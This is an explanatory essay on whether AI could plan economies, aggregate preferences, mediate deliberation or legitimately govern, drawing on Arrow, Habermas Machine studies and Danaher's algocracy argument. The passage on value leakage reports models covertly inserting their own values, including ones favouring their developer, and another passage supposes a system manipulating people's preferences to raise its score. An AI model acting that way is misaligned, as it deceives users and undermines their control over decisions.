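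The futuristic control room usually shown in photographs of the project was a prototype, and the government never ran the economy from it. The telex network was more useful. In October 1972, officials used it to keep supplies moving during a strike by truck owners.

The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn before anyone could establish whether it had improved production. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes it as a feedback system that left decisions to people. Cybersyn did not calculate a national plan or replace prices, so its history is weak evidence for either side of the debate.

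### Planning inside firms

Large companies already do a lot of central planning. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives examples from American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock.

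Mises had already answered this argument in 1920. He wrote that the branches of a large enterprise can keep meaningful accounts because markets outside it set prices for what they use. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that AI does not change this. Walmart knows what a lorry driver's time is worth because other companies also hire drivers, and it learns that its prices are too high when customers shop elsewhere. It can also judge its plans by profit, while a country has no equally simple objective.

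This is a good reply to anyone who wants to run the whole economy as a single firm like Walmart, but it does not show how large the outside market has to be. A country might plan electricity or rail freight centrally and still let markets set wages and steel prices. Shalizi agrees that planning works in a limited area with good data and a clear objective, and expects such areas to grow as computers improve.

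### AI and local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that advanced AI would weaken Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it increases the amount of information headquarters can process. Their model asks whether headquarters or local managers should control the assets of a business, such as a chain of N cafés. Once headquarters can obtain the local knowledge, central control creates more value whenever:

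λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

In the model, K is the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. λ is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's value, before the gain from coordination, that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 50 cafés, central control is better only when λ exceeds about 2.4. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.2. But if the managers' knowledge stays in their heads, local control is better.

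The model predicts larger firms and more concentrated industries. In American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, which fits the prediction. But most of the rise came before modern AI, and computers are only one possible cause.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb, who helped develop the model of prediction and judgement, thinks AI could have the opposite effect. He points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains, while a franchise manual already spells out much of the local work. With AI, a café owner might forecast demand well enough to leave the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

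Much depends on who has access to the best AI. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu warned that even in a market economy, a few technology companies might centralise information, which would also concentrate political power.

Simulations have not settled whether computers could plan an economy. Fernández Salguero examined a computer model in which a planner and two kinds of market ran the same artificial economies, each with 150 industries. In the test economies, the planner scored 0.11 on a measure of harm, against 0.27 and 0.31 for the markets. But the planner knew which inputs each industry needed, and the simulated firms did not use that information. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firm. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not show that planning is better in practice.

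Some AI developers side with Hayek. The company Thinking Machines argued that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and that a centralised intelligence would face the same problem (Wall Street Journal, quoted in DBx, 2026).

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that AI could not fully replace the judgement of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but cannot say what, because she knows the community and has her own reputation at stake. The essay concedes that driving once seemed to depend on the same kind of tacit skill, and that robotaxis now drive without anyone having written that skill down as rules. It maintains that reading people is a different kind of task, but this is a prediction that later AI systems may disprove.

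Its example of the Sony Walkman is harder to answer. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and it was a success. People came to want it partly because it existed, so even a perfect record of their earlier wishes would not have revealed the demand. A planner with advanced AI could try out new products too, but would have to approve each trial, whereas Morita needed no permission from anyone outside Sony. The planner could instead give many independent people or programs their own resources to back their own ideas, and give more to those whose products sold, but that system would be very close to a market.

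## Can a machine work out what a society wants?

An economic planner needs a value for every product, and choosing those values is the part of planning that better computers help with least. The same difficulty arises in decisions few people would call political, such as how long a traffic light should stay green.

### A junction with two plans

Suppose 1,200 drivers and 300 pedestrians use a junction in the busiest hour, and engineers have drawn up two plans for timing the lights.

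| | Wait per driver | Wait per pedestrian | Total wait (person-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 42,000 |
| Plan B | 30 seconds | 25 seconds | 43,500 |

A program with the objective of minimising total waiting chooses plan A. That objective counts a second of a pedestrian's time the same as a second of a driver's. Let w be the value of a pedestrian's second compared with a driver's. Plan B is then better whenever:

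36,000 + 7,500w < 24,000 + 18,000w

This is true if w is more than about 1.14. Some residents would set w higher because pedestrians stand in the rain and many are children or old people. Others would set it below 1 because many drivers are at work. Sensors can measure every wait to a fraction of a second, but no traffic data contains w. Leaving w out of the program is still a choice, because it has the same effect as setting w to 1.

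Better data can change the decision. Cameras might show that pedestrians who wait a full minute often cross on red, and the engineers could then forecast the injuries under each plan. But the program would need another weight for how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to prevent one injury. The council could also try to keep the longest wait short instead of adding up waits. That would favour plan B, under which nobody waits more than 30 seconds.

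### When majorities go in circles

The council could ask people what they want and have a program combine the answers, instead of letting engineers choose the weights. Suppose a town can afford a road, a clinic or a tax cut, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Road | Clinic | Tax cut |
| Group 2 | Clinic | Tax cut | Road |
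| Group 3 | Tax cut | Road | Clinic |

Two of the three groups prefer the road to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the road. Whatever the town chooses, two-thirds of its voters would prefer another option. If the council holds two votes in a row, their order decides the result. If the first vote is between the road and the clinic, the road wins and then loses to the tax cut. If the first vote is between the clinic and the tax cut, the clinic wins and then loses to the road. A program that only scheduled the votes could therefore determine what the town chose.

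The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered every possible procedure for turning individual rankings into a ranking for the group, and asked whether any could meet a few modest conditions. In plain words, the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists are:

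- The procedure works whatever rankings people have.
- It always ranks the options consistently and never produces a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least two people and three options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

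The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose each of five councillors gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the road first, the clinic second and the tax cut last. The other two rank the clinic first, the tax cut second and the road last. The clinic wins with seven points to the road's six. If the council drops the tax cut, which nobody ranked first, the road wins instead, by three votes to two.

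Hayek objected that central planners could not obtain the information they needed. Arrow's theorem applies even to a planner who has that information, because the proof takes everyone's full ranking of the options as given. A machine that could read every mind would still have to break one of the theorem's conditions, and which one it breaks can change the winner. The same constraint applies to parliaments and elections, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer people to machines.

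In practice the problem is often milder. Majority rule meets all the conditions when there are only two options. It also works when the options lie along one scale, such as a tax rate, and each voter prefers rates closer to their own ideal. The middle voter's favourite rate then beats every other rate. Clear cycles also seem to be uncommon in real elections. Scholars disagree about what the theorem means for democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took it as proof that "populist democracy" is impossible, while the economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone don't provide enough information for a good social choice.

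### Comparing how much people care

Sen's reading suggests that the problem could be avoided if a machine could score how much each group would benefit from each option. A ranking shows that group 1 prefers the road over the clinic, but not how much the difference matters to them.

| | Road | Clinic | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
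| Total | 14 | 16 | 14 |

The rankings are unchanged, but the cycle is gone and the clinic wins. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this kind of richer information "the most promising route of escape" from Arrow's result.

Adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same for every group. If group 3's points should count for more than 1.2 times as much as everyone else's, the tax cut wins instead. This factor plays the same role as w at the junction. A machine could collect evidence about it from incomes, health records or brain scans, but someone would have to decide which of these sources measures what matters. A poor person who has learned to expect little may report being content, and people disagree about whether that makes her claim weaker.

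Even perfect measurements of people's welfare would not settle how to combine them. A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls might look first at whoever is worst off. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that even when people's welfare is fully comparable, the workable rules must ignore a range of questions about how it is distributed. Comparing welfare therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility but requires another value judgement.

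### Preferences that change

Combining preferences takes them as given, but they can rest on mistakes. A voter might oppose the clinic because she wrongly believes it would replace the town's hospital. A machine could tell her the facts, or estimate what she would want if she knew them. The only sure way to test that estimate is to tell her the facts and ask again.

Correcting people's factual mistakes does not help with unjust preferences. If most residents want the clinic to turn away immigrants, a program that counts every wish equally will recommend turning them away. A program that leaves out unjust wishes needs a rule for identifying them. Constitutional rights that a majority cannot vote away are rules of this kind, but people wrote them and courts still argue about what they mean.

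People also change their minds when they hear each other's reasons, and sometimes they think of something new. At the junction, a resident might propose an island in the middle of the road, so that pedestrians could cross in two short stages. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that deliberation produces new solutions as well as combining existing knowledge. It also states that there is "no established science telling us what goal function to optimize for" in a society.

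If people form their preferences partly through discussion, there may be no settled answer for a machine to find beforehand. Rewarding a system for satisfying people is also risky, because it could raise its score by persuading them to want whatever is easiest to supply.

### Values laundering

A government may find it convenient to present a disputed value judgement as a calculation. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses the term "values laundering" for AI systems that hide such judgements "behind a veneer of algorithmic neutrality". If the council announces that a computer found plan A optimal, the statement is true for w = 1. But it leaves out w, so a resident who objects appears to be disputing the arithmetic.

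Caputo's other examples come from cost-benefit analysis, where officials have to put a value on preventing a death and choose a discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. Suppose a flood barrier costs £100,000 now and will prevent £1 million of damage in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the benefit counts as about £228,000 today, so the barrier is worth building. At 7 per cent, it counts as about £34,000, so the barrier is not worth building. Economists can offer evidence about interest rates and future growth, but choosing the discount rate also involves a judgement about how much people living now should give up for people living later.

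Caputo acknowledges that this problem is older than AI, since politicians have long used scientific advisers in a similar way. He thinks AI suits high-volume decisions with clear criteria, such as many benefit claims. For disputes about values, such as privacy against security, he wants AI to clarify the choice and leave it to democratic institutions. At the junction, a program can easily do this by reporting that plan A is better if w is below 1.14 and plan B is better if w is above it. Councillors could then debate the value of w in public.

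A language model may also introduce values that no official chose. *Value Leakage* (2026) defines value leakage as a model's own values influencing its answer against the user's explicit or implied wishes. The leakage is covert if someone who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer was unbiased. The researchers look for leakage by comparing a model's answers to different versions of a prompt. They attribute some patterns in the answers of Anthropic's Claude models to values that favour Anthropic, but warn that inferring a model's values in this way is uncertain. An official who asked a model for a neutral recommendation could therefore pass on the model's values without knowing it.

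### A machine that mediates

A machine might help people reach agreement among themselves instead of choosing values for them. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It used Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that is now far out of date, but the machine's basic design remains influential.

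Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to each other. Each person wrote a short opinion, and one language model drafted many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the program used these rankings in a simulated election. The participants then ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The program produced revised statements, and the participants voted again.

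To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

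The process also brought people's own views closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically.

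The effect on minorities was mixed. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view the same weight. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 36 per cent. But people's own opinions moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority's influence on the statements is an average across the experiments. It does not guarantee the minority in a particular group the same influence.

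In spring 2023 the researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. On asylum, a government that followed the majority would have made opposite decisions before and after the discussion. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine did not check facts, so the new majority was not necessarily better informed than the old one.

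### The mediator's own value judgements

Arrow's theorem still applies to the Habermas Machine, because the machine has to choose one statement from many. It used the Schulze method, which compares every pair of options and has a rule for resolving cycles. The method violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on a third. It would produce a three-way tie in the cycle over the road, the clinic and the tax cut.

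Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* why rankings seemed preferable to strength of feeling. An earlier version of the system added up predicted strengths of preference, which relies on the "questionable assumption" that the strength of one person's preference can be compared directly with another's. This method may also reward people who exaggerate. They note that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. Whoever controls the rule makes a value judgement for everyone who uses the system.

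Aiming for agreement is itself a choice. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection, based on Habermas's own theory, that deliberation should not be organised to produce consensus. In 2024, Tessler and his co-authors had answered a similar worry by saying that a group statement can describe a continuing disagreement, and that members may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

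*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes another study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI was running it, especially if they were already sceptical about AI. An assembly that used AI in this way could therefore lose the people most likely to object to it.

The experiments also covered only small groups. For a discussion among 1,000 residents, the 2026 paper proposes 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find than in one summary of 1,000 opinions.

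But combining groups in stages can distort the result. If each level simply followed its majority, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The machine looks for common ground instead of counting majorities, so it might avoid this, but nobody has shown that it would. Assigning people to different tables could change the result as much as redrawing electoral districts can change an election.

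### Agents that speak for people

Mediation still takes up people's time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where an AI agent takes part in discussions for its user. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. It then regularly checks for open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. In each one it writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes proposes one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from the rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and each week they get an email request to review one of its actions.

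By the time of the report, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means most alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745, while those written after an interview about the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions by unsupervised agents began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes on their users did not produce more distinctive opinions.

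The most likely explanation is that the underlying language models fill gaps in the notes with their default views. The evidence is indirect, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the study did not test whether users agreed with what their agents had written. But if the explanation is right, a thousand agents could appear to show broad public agreement while mostly repeating one model's default views.

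Users were supposed to catch such errors, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes does not change its earlier contributions to similar discussions, so the more active an agent is, the more of its past work the user has to check.

The group statements had a different weakness, which was that they were hard to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing such statements, using two language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that the agents would best recognise as theirs, but these scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored about 3.4, but its statements represented the agents less well. Statements that everyone can accept tend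 to be vague, because details such as a budget and a deadline give people something to oppose.

Delegating deliberation to agents may also defeat much of its purpose. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people reconsidered their views after reading what others thought. On Habermolt, agents do the reading for their users, and the researchers could not tell whether the discussions changed any user's mind.

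### Accepting a lost vote

Some disagreements will remain however good the mediator is, so a society also needs the losing side to accept the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 American online workers to test whether AI could strengthen this consent. The participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants.

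About half of the participants had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw an interactive display of the people interviewed, arranged by a language model's predictions of how strongly they would support each proposal, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. This gave four groups, including one that had neither the interview nor the display. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had simulated the decisions and selected the profiles in the display to match the announced result.

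The display raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and their understanding of the decision process by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, which could have been due to chance. The display did not change people's support for the policies or make them more willing to talk to those who disagreed. The interview made participants feel more heard, but the display raised trust by only about 0.18 among those interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing.

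The display increased trust in a result that the researchers had fixed in advance. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but was reassured on hearing their own recording among the others. Although the recordings were genuine, they gave a false picture of the balance of opinion. A government could use the same design to help people understand a fair decision or to make them accept a rigged one. The study measured how legitimate the process felt to participants, not whether anyone had the right to decide.

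### From agreement to decision

None of these systems made a public decision. The Habermas Machine drafted statements, and people voted on them. Fulay and colleagues' system predicted views and presented them to voters. The participants interviewed afterwards wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions, but not to make the final decision. Habermolt comes closest to replacing people, because its users take no part when their agents write and vote, but its statements are not binding. If a council agreed to adopt every winning statement automatically, the agents would in effect be legislating, and the council would be accountable for allowing it.

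The way the United States allocates donated kidneys shows how public discussion can influence an automated decision. According to Tessler and co-authors (2026), the system in the early 2000s took account of time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After consulting patients, doctors and the public many times, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten factors.

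A computer now applies that formula whenever a kidney becomes available, so no committee has to debate which patient deserves it. Agreeing on the formula took many years, and AI mediation might have sped this up. A town could manage its junction the same way. Councillors would vote on w after hearing from residents, and software would time the lights every day.

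## Would government by a more competent machine be legitimate?

Suppose the councillors let a machine choose w, the value of a second of a pedestrian's time, and then everything else the town decides. For ten years its decisions turn out better than theirs did. Some residents still object that nobody gave the machine the right to rule. Its good record is an answer to this objection only if good results give a ruler that right.

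Philosophers disagree about whether government by a more competent machine would be legitimate. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three positions. Pure instrumentalists hold that a procedure's legitimacy depends only on its results. Pure proceduralists judge it by how it treats people, for example whether they can understand it and take part. Danaher favours the third position, a mixture of the two. He argues that a pure instrumentalist might have to accept cruelty to a witness if it made verdicts more accurate, and a pure proceduralist might have to accept a respectful procedure that clearly led to disaster.

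Much of the writing on automated decisions leaves out this debate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated systems often invoke legitimacy without drawing on the philosophy behind it, and confuse it with accuracy, expertise or efficiency.

### The case from competence

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that the government should not enforce these verdicts, even if the defendant happens to be guilty. His "competence principle" holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or significantly alter their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or by incompetent or morally unreasonable people.

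Brennan applies the principle to elections, which also impose serious consequences on people who did not agree to them. Voters have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. He would therefore restrict the vote to people who can show some competence, perhaps in an exam. His argument concerns voters, but a supporter of machine rule could extend it:

1. It is unjust to impose high-stakes decisions by force unless competent decision-makers make them competently.
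2. Voters and politicians often fail this test.
3. The machine passes it.
4. It is therefore unjust to leave such decisions to voters and politicians when the machine is available.

Even if a machine would govern more competently than people, it does not follow that it should rule. Brennan says that incompetence is a reason to deny someone power, not that competence entitles anyone to it. A country could meet his standard by excluding the worst-informed voters and leaving the rest in charge.

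Brennan's principle is also demanding for machines, because it applies to every decision separately. A court cannot defend a careless verdict by pointing out that the jury did well in other cases. If a machine set 99 taxes sensibly but set the hundredth because of a quirk in its training, the principle would forbid the government to enforce the hundredth.

The Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues directly for machine rule. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give it goals and constraints, and it gives them policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra uses the box to stand for a future AI, and argues from three premises:

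- A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
- It should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
- AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering, social affairs and economics.

He concludes that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. He calls the defence shallow partly because it leaves out problems such as bias and the loss of liberty, and he accepts that it fails if the third premise is false.

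Sætra considers the objection that people will not regard a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. He replies that few people take part in making policy now, and that under his system everyone would be equally excluded from the details but could still debate the goals, which are easier to understand. He answers the objection that machines cannot make moral decisions by arguing that a ban on machine decisions affecting people's wellbeing would also rule out driverless cars and even brake assistance.

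The plan depends on separating values from policies, but the box, like the program at the junction, would need a weight for every trade-off, such as noise against jobs near an airport. If people set all these weights, they still do much of the governing, but if the box sets them, it makes value judgements that Sætra meant to leave to people. He recognises that technical decisions are political too, and has since advised against going "all out" on technocracy, in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*.

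### "What makes you boss?"

Political philosophers use "epistocracy" to mean rule by those who know most. The American philosopher David Estlund accepts much of the case for it. He thinks some political questions have correct answers and some people know more of those answers than others. But he denies that their knowledge gives them authority, asking in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

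A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund argues that if knowledge were enough to give someone the right to rule, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics the right to rule everyone else. He finds the argument no better when it is made for economists, and it is no better for a machine.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) proposes a different test. A justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but many mistaken views still count. Even if the pope knows God's will, a government may not coerce atheists on that basis, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

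The claim that a machine would decide best would have to pass the same test. It might pass where people agree on the goal, as they do about road safety. For income tax, the machine's supporters would need a standard for correct decisions that socialists and libertarians both accept. Estlund also thinks citizens could reasonably suspect that educated voters share a hidden bias that outweighs their education. Citizens could suspect the same of a machine because of what its developers trained it on.

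The quality of decisions still matters to Estlund. If fairness were all that counted, he points out, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, which give everyone an equal chance of affecting the outcome. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer who privately believes a prisoner is innocent should not open the cell, because trials have some tendency to reach the right verdict and people with very different views can accept that they do. Democracy, in his view, has to do better than chance and be the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures, so a more accurate procedure that is not generally acceptable does not displace it.

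In his reply on Cato Unbound (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund had conceded in *On Bosses* that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that reasonable people can object to every plausible system of government, including democracy, so no government would pass Estlund's test. If he is right, the test gives no special reason to reject machines.

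Others have looked for arguments against expert rule that do not need the test. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that Estlund fails to block every form of epistocracy, and suggests in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the choice of ruler can change which policies are possible. Suppose an elected council can choose between plans worth 4, 6 and 8, because residents trust it enough to cooperate. It misses the best plan and gets 6. Residents cooperate less with a machine, so the same plans are worth 1, 3 and 5 under its rule. The machine chooses the best plan but gets only 5. The result could be reversed in a country whose citizens trust machines more than politicians.

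Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* examines when people have reason to obey an expert. They do if obedience helps them do what they already have reason to do, and if they can identify and follow good directives more reliably than they could work out the answer themselves. Viehoff argues that in a society with many moral outlooks, citizens either lack such a reason or have reason to follow different experts, so no expert gains authority over everyone. A conservative and a socialist might each do well to follow an AI model's advice, but probably not the same model's.

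### The threat of algocracy

Danaher borrowed the structure of Estlund's argument and applied it to algorithms. By algocracy he means a system in which computer programs organise public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He is not describing a machine that seizes power. Officials might adopt one useful program after another, each for good reasons, until nobody could follow how the government reached its decisions. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

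1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do either.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise depends on the moral equality of citizens. Danaher argues that if a government is going to force people to do something, those people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the decision. They do not need to follow every line of code, but it is not enough to know that a program "finds tax evaders".

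He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kettles. The workers understand why this is efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software. Public systems can be harder to follow, because companies protect them as trade secrets, governments hide them from people who might cheat, machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and each program interacts with many others.

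Some of this has changed since 2016, because language models can now explain a decision in plain words to anyone who asks. But as Posner warned about AI judges, the stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. Even a clear explanation does not give citizens a part in making the decision.

One response is to resist the systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technology is everywhere and often hard to notice. He also doubts that it is desirable, because algorithms can help an understaffed tax agency find evaders, whose unpaid taxes would fund public services. Algorithms may also be fairer than human officials. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suggests that privileged people may prefer human discretion because it favours them. Danaher does not fully endorse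 this, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design could reduce them.

The alternative is to keep the algorithms and find some way for people to stay involved. Danaher examines four proposals.

| Proposal | How it might help | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person can check a decision and overrule it | If only experts understand the system, power passes to the experts |
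| Enhancement of the mind by drugs or implants | More people could follow complex decisions | Modest improvements would not be enough, and the technology hardly exists |
| "Sousveillance", in which citizens record and monitor officials | Citizens gain evidence of their own | Recordings do not show how an algorithm reached its result |
| A personal AI for each citizen | It can interpret the government's algorithms | People would depend on whoever built it, and might simply do as it advised |

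The personal AI is much more realistic now than when he wrote. His doubt about it came from chess, where people and computers had begun to play as teams. The best human players were not always the best partners, because they overruled the computer too often. Likewise, an assistant that understands government much better than its user may be most useful to people who stop questioning it.

Danaher thinks combining two steps might work. The law could restrict governments to algorithms that human experts can understand, and enhancement could bring everyone else up to the experts' level. He regards both steps as very difficult.

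The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk finds a similar problem with explanations. A government can tell a claimant what would have changed the decision, for instance that she would have received the benefit if she had earned £50 less. It can also publish how the system works. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both approaches promise to empower individuals but leave them dependent in new ways. She wants explanations designed for public scrutiny instead.

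### Does opacity matter in itself?

Sætra replies to Danaher that governments are already hard to understand. Politicians rely on economists whose models they cannot follow, and judge the advice by its results. He thinks citizens could judge the magical box the same way. Danaher had anticipated this argument, and answered that dependence on experts is a compromise people should escape if they can, so it cannot justify a deeper dependence on machines.

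Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions the premise both share. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of what rulers owe the public. For example, a minister who closes a hospital and refuses to say why wrongs the patients, because ministers owe them reasons. A machine does not seem able to owe anyone reasons, so it cannot breach that duty. Volkov concludes that the standards people use for human rulers apply to machines with less force, and that opponents of algocracy need new arguments. He does not conclude that algocracy is legitimate.

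Volkov's argument becomes important only when no officials are left in charge. Until then, a minister who lets an unexplained program close the hospital still owes the patients an explanation, and breaches that duty by having none to give. The argument then has the odd consequence that a government could escape the charge of opacity by removing the last person able to commit the wrong. The better conclusion may be that people who set up a government have a duty not to create a ruler that cannot owe its subjects anything.

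Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, shares Danaher's worry and thinks the threat has troubling implications for social justice, but still finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms to support their decisions.

### Politics without a fixed goal

Estlund and Danaher allow that there may be a best policy for a machine to find, but other writers doubt that governing is mainly a matter of finding one. The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger stress that people in a democracy also learn through elections, protest and argument. They find out what works, and they also change their minds about what they want.

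A machine that had perfectly served the goals of the British electorate in 1900 would have had no reason to give women the vote, because the electorate was all male and most of them had not asked for it. Campaigners spent decades changing the electorate's goals. A modern machine could look for unmet demands and invite people to reconsider, but people would still have to change their own minds. This is a stronger argument for keeping people in charge of goals than for keeping them in charge of each policy.

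The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023) that machines could not run politics, however much data and computing power they had. Many people assume the opposite and argue only about whether machines should. Innerarity thinks the strictly political part of government calls for the kind of decision that people make well and machines make poorly.

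This is a claim about ability, so evidence could refute it, and machines have already learned to do many things that people once thought machines could not do. The claim is most convincing where people have not yet formed their preferences, but in those cases a politician cannot know what they want either.

### The non-delegable core

The most developed case for reserving some decisions to people makes no claim about what machines can do. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, defend a "non-delegable core", a name that Zeynep Engin and David Hand introduced in 2025 for governing decisions that need a human decision-maker however capable the machine is. It covers decisions that:

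- determine fundamental rights;
- exercise coercive power;
- have irreversible consequences; or
- require moral judgement about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance.

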